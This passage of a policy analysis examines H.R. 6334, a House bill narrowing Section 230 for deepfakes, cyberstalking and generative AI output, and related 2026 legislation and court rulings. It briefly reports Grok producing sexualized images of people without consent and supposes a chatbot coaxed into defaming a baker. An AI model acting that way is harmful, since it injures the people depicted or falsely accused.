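In other respects the bill would widen the Act. It would delete an exception in the criminal provisions for people who publish intimate images of themselves, which a man might otherwise invoke after posting a video of himself with a former partner. It would also extend the notice and removal rules to posts connected with cyberstalking, and to far more websites. The Act applies mainly to sites whose primary purpose is to carry user-generated content. It exempts sites, including most newspapers, that mostly publish their own selected material and have comments as an incidental feature. H.R. 6334 would cover nearly every website or app open to the public, with exceptions for broadband, email, messaging and data storage. Auchincloss promoted the bill by comparing AI companies with journalists, but it would also give news sites a removal duty that they do not have now.

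The broader coverage would also include chatbots and standalone image generators, but it might not help much. The removal duty applies to material "published on" a platform, and an image that an app delivers privately to one customer may not count.

His office's announcement describes a stricter duty of care than the one in the introduced text. It lists processes for investigating reports and for removing material that the provider "knows or has reason to know" is one of the harms. Both processes were in the 2024 bill but are not in H.R. 6334, where the duty to remove begins when the victim requests it or a court finds the content unlawful. Danielle Citron, whose proposal shaped the earlier bill, also said in the announcement that the new one would require platforms to investigate, and Deseret News repeated the point.

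The difference affects one of Auchincloss's main claims. He told Alter that the bill would make companies act before reports arrive instead of reacting to them. Almost the only support for that claim in the text is the requirement that companies have a process to prevent the harms "to the extent practicable". The list of duties is again only a minimum, so a court could decide that a reasonable process includes investigation or scanning. Regulators could also add such a requirement. But the procedure the bill itself describes is for removal and starts when a victim complains, much like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

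### Recommendation algorithms and the wider package

Auchincloss's complaints about social media go well beyond hosting. His 2024 remark about "freedom of reach" concerned algorithmic amplification. In 2025, he told Question Everything that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Chinese Communist Party have more control over the content a child consumes than the child's teacher does. Deehan (2025), in *Auchincloss eyes new tech regs in Democratic reboot*, reported that Auchincloss wanted Democrats to campaign for freedom from "digital dopamine merchants". He proposed no specific rule for ranking or recommending content in these remarks, and neither of his Section 230 bills mentions recommendation algorithms.

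Other members of Congress have written such a rule. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) from Senator Kelly's office describes a duty of reasonable care in designing, training, testing and running the algorithms that social media platforms use. A leading sponsor of the House version, H.R. 6266, said in a December 2025 statement for the record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) that it would amend Section 230 and let families sue when platforms negligently expose users to harmful content that leads to injury or death. The Argument's article instead proposes withdrawing the immunity from platforms that actively promote content with recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards software for achieving a set goal.

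H.R. 6334 might affect amplification indirectly. A plaintiff could argue that a feed that rewards cruel or sensational posts "encourages" them, making the platform partly responsible for their creation. That reading would be ambitious because the algorithm usually acts on a post that already exists. A plaintiff could also argue that the recommendation system is a generative model, but that term ordinarily means software that produces something new, and most recommendation systems select and order other people's material. Congress would need a different bill to adopt the Third Circuit's approach in *Anderson*.

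Auchincloss introduced H.R. 6334 as one of three bills he called the UnAnxious Generation package, after Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which blames social media for harming childhood. He told Alter that the bills target what social media companies value most: their legal immunity, their advertising revenue and teenagers' time. The Parents Over Platforms Act, which he introduced with the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, would have parents enter a child's age when they set up a phone. The app store would pass the age range to relevant apps to keep children under 13 out of restricted ones.

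The third bill would impose a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion to pay for tutoring, vocational schools and local journalism, according to *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025), published by his office. The tax would make holding people's attention less profitable for the largest companies, but they could still rank posts in their feeds however they like.

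## Objections on speech and innovation, and the events of 2026

Critics of a duty of care often argue that it would make services delete lawful speech. A service takes a legal risk by leaving up a disputed post and usually loses only the post by deleting it. In 2025 the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other critics made this argument against the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to Deseret News (2025), they said the act's short deadline and broad language could push platforms to rely on automated filters and to remove news reporting, protest images and LGBTQ content.

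They were not discussing Auchincloss's bill, H.R. 6334, but the objection applies to it with more force because it would keep the act's 48-hour deadline, extend it to cyberstalking, and threaten platforms with the loss of Section 230 immunity.

### Removing lawful speech

Cyberstalking is harder to identify than an intimate image, which a moderator can usually recognize on sight. The moderator may not be able to tell harassment from persistent criticism. Suppose a customer posts six reviews in a week saying that a baker's bread made his daughter ill, and the baker asks the site to remove them as cyberstalking. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill requires that the posts be directed at the baker without her consent, cause her serious and reasonable distress, and not refer to a matter of public concern. The consent condition would protect almost no bad reviews, since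 hardly anyone consents to one. Food safety is surely a matter of public concern, so the site could refuse. But it would have two days to decide, without knowing whether the story is true. The baker's request would not have to address public concern, and the penalty of perjury covers only her statement of who she is.

The bill contains three possible replies to the objection. Its First Amendment clause, like the one in the 2024 bill, forbids reading the amendments in a way that infringes constitutional rights. That limits what the government may do, but critics worry that private companies will delete lawful posts out of caution, which the clause does not prevent. Another provision protects a platform from claims over material it removes in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. This makes deletion even safer for the platform and does not protect the person whose post was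 removed.

The exclusion for matters of public concern is a better answer because it gives a site a legal ground for refusing a request. The immunity also depends on having a reasonable process, so a site should not lose it over one honest mistake. But the bill gives the reviewer no way to contest the removal. Copyright law's notice procedure lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, and Congress could copy that feature.

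Danielle Citron, the law professor whose proposal shaped the 2024 bill, gives a different reply in the announcement by Congressman Auchincloss's office. She says online abuse "silences victims". If a woman leaves a social network to escape a stalker, her speech is lost too. This is a good reason to accept some mistaken removals, but it does not show that they would be rare. In the same announcement, Maloy says that companies that "take this seriously" will keep their protections. This only restates the bill's goal, since the critics expect serious companies to delete too much.

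### Recommendations and the cost of litigation

A second objection, about algorithmic amplification, is that platforms would often win on First Amendment grounds even if Congress withdrew Section 230 immunity for their recommendations. The Supreme Court has described platforms' curation of posts as protected expression. A suit over a feed of upsetting but lawful videos might therefore still fail, but later and at greater expense than it does now.

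This objection is aimed at proposals to regulate ranking, such as the Algorithm Accountability Act. It bears on Auchincloss mainly because of his 2024 remark that algorithms have no First Amendment rights. A fair reply is that the First Amendment does not protect every kind of expression, and a company that recommends a defamatory video it knows is false might be liable. Some claims would therefore be valid, and the dispute is about whether they justify the cost of defending against the rest. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs platform regulation at a Stanford program, called Section 230 "not sacrosanct" but said she had yet to see an option that would improve on it, according to Tech Policy Press. She was talking about changing the law in general.

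The cost argument does apply to H.R. 6334, because the bill's requirement of a reasonable process would make early dismissal harder. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's main benefit is getting bad cases dismissed early. Without early dismissal, the threat of a suit is enough to make many sites delete a post. He quotes the Ninth Circuit's own Roommates.com opinion, which warned against "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

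Masnick was criticizing a ruling that the Ninth Circuit issued on August 10, 2026. Families, school districts and state attorneys general had filed thousands of suits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others continue. Meta appealed immediately. A defendant must ordinarily wait until a case ends to appeal, but courts make an exception for a few rights that a trial would destroy, such as the right of some government officials not to stand trial.

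Meta argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from suit, but the court held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (published by FindLaw) that the law provides a defense to liability, which can defeat a claim but does not guarantee that a defendant will avoid trial. The court said an appeals court can still uphold the defense after judgment. It also noted that Congress grants immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to, as in a public health law that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have directly decided the question, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

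The critics have a reasonable textual argument. Section 230 bars both bringing a "cause of action" and imposing liability under a conflicting state law, and the ban on bringing a cause of action seems to add nothing if the law only prevents liability. The court answered that Congress may have repeated itself for safety, or may have meant that ban to cover suits for court orders instead of damages. Masnick also cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, for the view that negotiators added the sentence to prevent litigation. The official report on those negotiations described the changes as minor, and the court thought that would be a surprising way to describe a new immunity from suit.

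The ruling raises the cost of litigation less than some of its critics suggest. A judge can still dismiss a suit at the outset, although EFF wrote that anyone hosting other people's speech would have to endure evidence-gathering or a trial before Section 230 could protect them. A service that wins dismissal is out of the case unless the plaintiff appeals. A service that loses can ask permission to appeal early, although Meta had tried this once and the trial judge refused. The extra cost falls on services whose immunity a trial judge wrongly rejects, because they must now defend the whole case before an appeals court can correct the mistake. A large company can afford to do that, but EFF's concern about small message boards and local internet providers is more persuasive, because they might settle or delete posts instead.

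H.R. 6334 would worsen the problem, because judges would probably deny more early motions. In the baker's suit over a reader's comment, the newspaper might have to produce its moderation records and go to trial before it could appeal the loss of its immunity. Congress could limit this by telling judges to decide the immunity question early, as Citron has tentatively suggested, or by allowing an immediate appeal, but the bill includes neither measure.

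However, critics can no longer argue, at least in the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, that such a bill would take away a right never to face trial. EPIC, the privacy group that endorsed Auchincloss's 2024 bill, had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs and described the result as a blow to the tech giants.

### Small AI developers

The arguments about moderation and early dismissal mostly concern companies that host other people's posts. A separate objection is that AI developers, especially small ones, could not survive lawsuits over text their users prompted. Jess Miers, the University of Akron law professor who expects generative AI to need an immunity of its own, made this argument in *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, a June 2023 Reason article about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. She said that independent developers were offering many products like ChatGPT and were "likely unequipped" for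 the litigation that Section 230 usually prevents. Brown repeated the innovation argument in Reason in early 2026, about generative AI generally.

The objection has some force against H.R. 6334, whose generative-model clause has no exception for small companies. Suppose a student builds a recipe assistant on another company's model, and a user coaxes it into accusing a baker of poisoning people. If the baker sued, the student might well win, for instance because the student was not at fault, but proving this would cost money. OpenAI could afford to defend itself against a defamation claim over ChatGPT, but the student might have to shut the product down.

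Brad Carson, the former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave the fullest reply at the March hearing, where Keller also testified. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he called granting a broad immunity to a young industry "a category error disguised as prudence". He pointed out that when Congress passed Section 230, 7% of Americans had access to the internet and Google did not exist. Companies kept the protection after they outgrew the reasons for it. That is a strong argument against a permanent immunity for the whole industry, but it does not address how the student would pay a lawyer, and it is compatible with an immunity that is temporary or limited to small developers.

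Carson's practical suggestions come closer to answering the objection. Agencies could set different liability standards for different categories of risk. Developers that passed an independent safety review could receive some legal protection. Mandatory insurance, priced by a system's capability and risk, could compensate victims. The student would then pay a known premium instead of facing an unpredictable legal bill, though a mandatory premium is also a burden on a free product. H.R. 6334 contains none of these measures. Carson's testimony does not mention Auchincloss or his bill. In it, Carson endorses a proposal by Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin to state that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI.

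The user's part in producing the output is easier to deal with, because a court applying ordinary negligence law can consider whether the user evaded reasonable safeguards and, if so, excuse the developer. Immunity would protect careless developers as well as careful ones.

### Whether the clause is necessary

If Section 230 never covered AI output, Congress may not need to exclude it. Reason's 2023 article went further and suggested that Hawley and Blumenthal would have had no reason to propose their bill unless the law already protected AI companies. The inference is weak, because legislators can write a bill to remove doubt, and what two senators did in 2023 is little evidence of what a 1996 law means.

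The question came up again in the first days of 2026, when users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were prompting its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of other people without their consent. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, told Gizmodo that the law does not protect chatbots like Grok. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who works on online abuse, agreed. In The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, she said that a company loses the protection if it makes "some kind of contribution" to the content, which she thought Grok easily did.

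Carson also believes the existing text excludes AI output, but he wants Congress to say so before judges decide otherwise. He cited *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 case in which the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a service even if it knew about a harmful post and left it up. Carson said many people regard the ruling as a misreading, and that later courts built on it until Section 230 also protected product design and algorithmic amplification.

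This answers the objection. A clarification is useful whenever courts might get the law wrong, and two federal trial courts have already protected search engines' automatic suggestions. But the reply works only if the clause is clear, and H.R. 6334 does not specify who "uses" a generative model. If a court decided that only the customer does, Congress would have done better to leave the definition alone.

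Franks also pointed out that the law on fabricated images is incomplete even where Section 230 does not apply. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims of intimate digital forgeries a federal right to sue (Axios, *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action*, 2026). Auchincloss's bill does not create this kind of claim.

### Auchincloss on Grok and Meta

Auchincloss presented his Deepfake Liability Act as a response to Grok. "This grotesque behavior will only get worse," he said in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026). He added that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg would have to treat "hosting sexualized deepfakes" as a matter for their boards under the bill.

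The word "hosting" understates what Auchincloss's bill covers. Musk's company was also making the images, which the bill's generative-model clause addresses more directly than its duty of care does. The duty of care might not cover many of the pictures. Gizmodo reported that they most commonly showed women in bikinis or clear tape, whereas the bill's definition of a sexually explicit forgery borrows from a federal law about nudity and sexual acts. A fabricated bikini picture would probably fall outside the duty of care unless it was part of a cyberstalking campaign.

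Grok also made the subject more partisan. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the committee to sign a letter demanding answers from Musk, and none did. She suggested they were unsure whether criticizing Musk meant criticizing President Trump.

Auchincloss was blunter about Meta when the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which is responsible for H.R. 6334, met on March 5 to consider nine other bills. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Auchincloss (2026) called the session "a Meta markup" and "a vehicle for a false flag operation by Meta". He presented it as a reward for the company's help with renovating the White House and for its data centers in Louisiana. The remarks fit his long-standing complaint about the power of technology lobbyists, but they do not concern liability for AI output.

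### The dispute over state AI laws

For much of 2026, Congress argued more about whether to preempt state AI laws, meaning override them with a federal law, than about Section 230. Trump had called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an executive order the next month. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) of the technology policy group TechFreedom argued that overriding state laws would still require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

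On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It proposed a federal framework for AI and a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* names four other members who joined the release, including Erin Houchin, Auchincloss's partner on the Parents Over Platforms Act, but not Auchincloss. His absence does not show that he opposed the draft.

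The ACLU did oppose the draft, arguing that it would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers. It noted that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The month before the draft appeared, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter warning that preemption could threaten Massachusetts's law against deepfake revenge pornography. That risk depends on the wording, since punishing a person who shares an image is different from regulating the developer of a model.

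Preemption matters to Auchincloss's argument because H.R. 6334 creates no right to sue. The baker would sue for defamation under state law, and a deepfake victim would often sue under state law for negligence or invasion of privacy. If Congress barred such claims against AI developers, denying them Section 230 immunity would make little difference. Carson told the Senate that preemption without a federal replacement would amount to a new immunity. The comparison is apt because Section 230 itself works partly by overriding inconsistent state law. How far the comparison applies to a particular bill depends on whether the bill leaves ordinary state tort law in place.

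### The bills of autumn 2026

By the fall, several members of Congress were proposing to make AI companies directly liable. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with federal power to block unsafe models. The draft, too, would override state AI laws. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

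On October 7, Trahan, like Auchincloss a House Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, calls it the CLAIM Act and says it aims to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. Trahan had also co-written the June preemption draft, so she evidently saw no contradiction between restricting state regulation and making lawsuits easier. Her proposal addresses what a plaintiff can sue for once Section 230 no longer applies, a question Auchincloss's proposal leaves to other laws.

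H.R. 6334 has made little progress. In late April 2026, Maloy was still its only cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6334* (2026). The latest House action listed is its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Auchincloss introduced it. Bills that had advanced further had also stalled. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not enact H.R. 6334 before the session ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and Auchincloss would have to reintroduce it.
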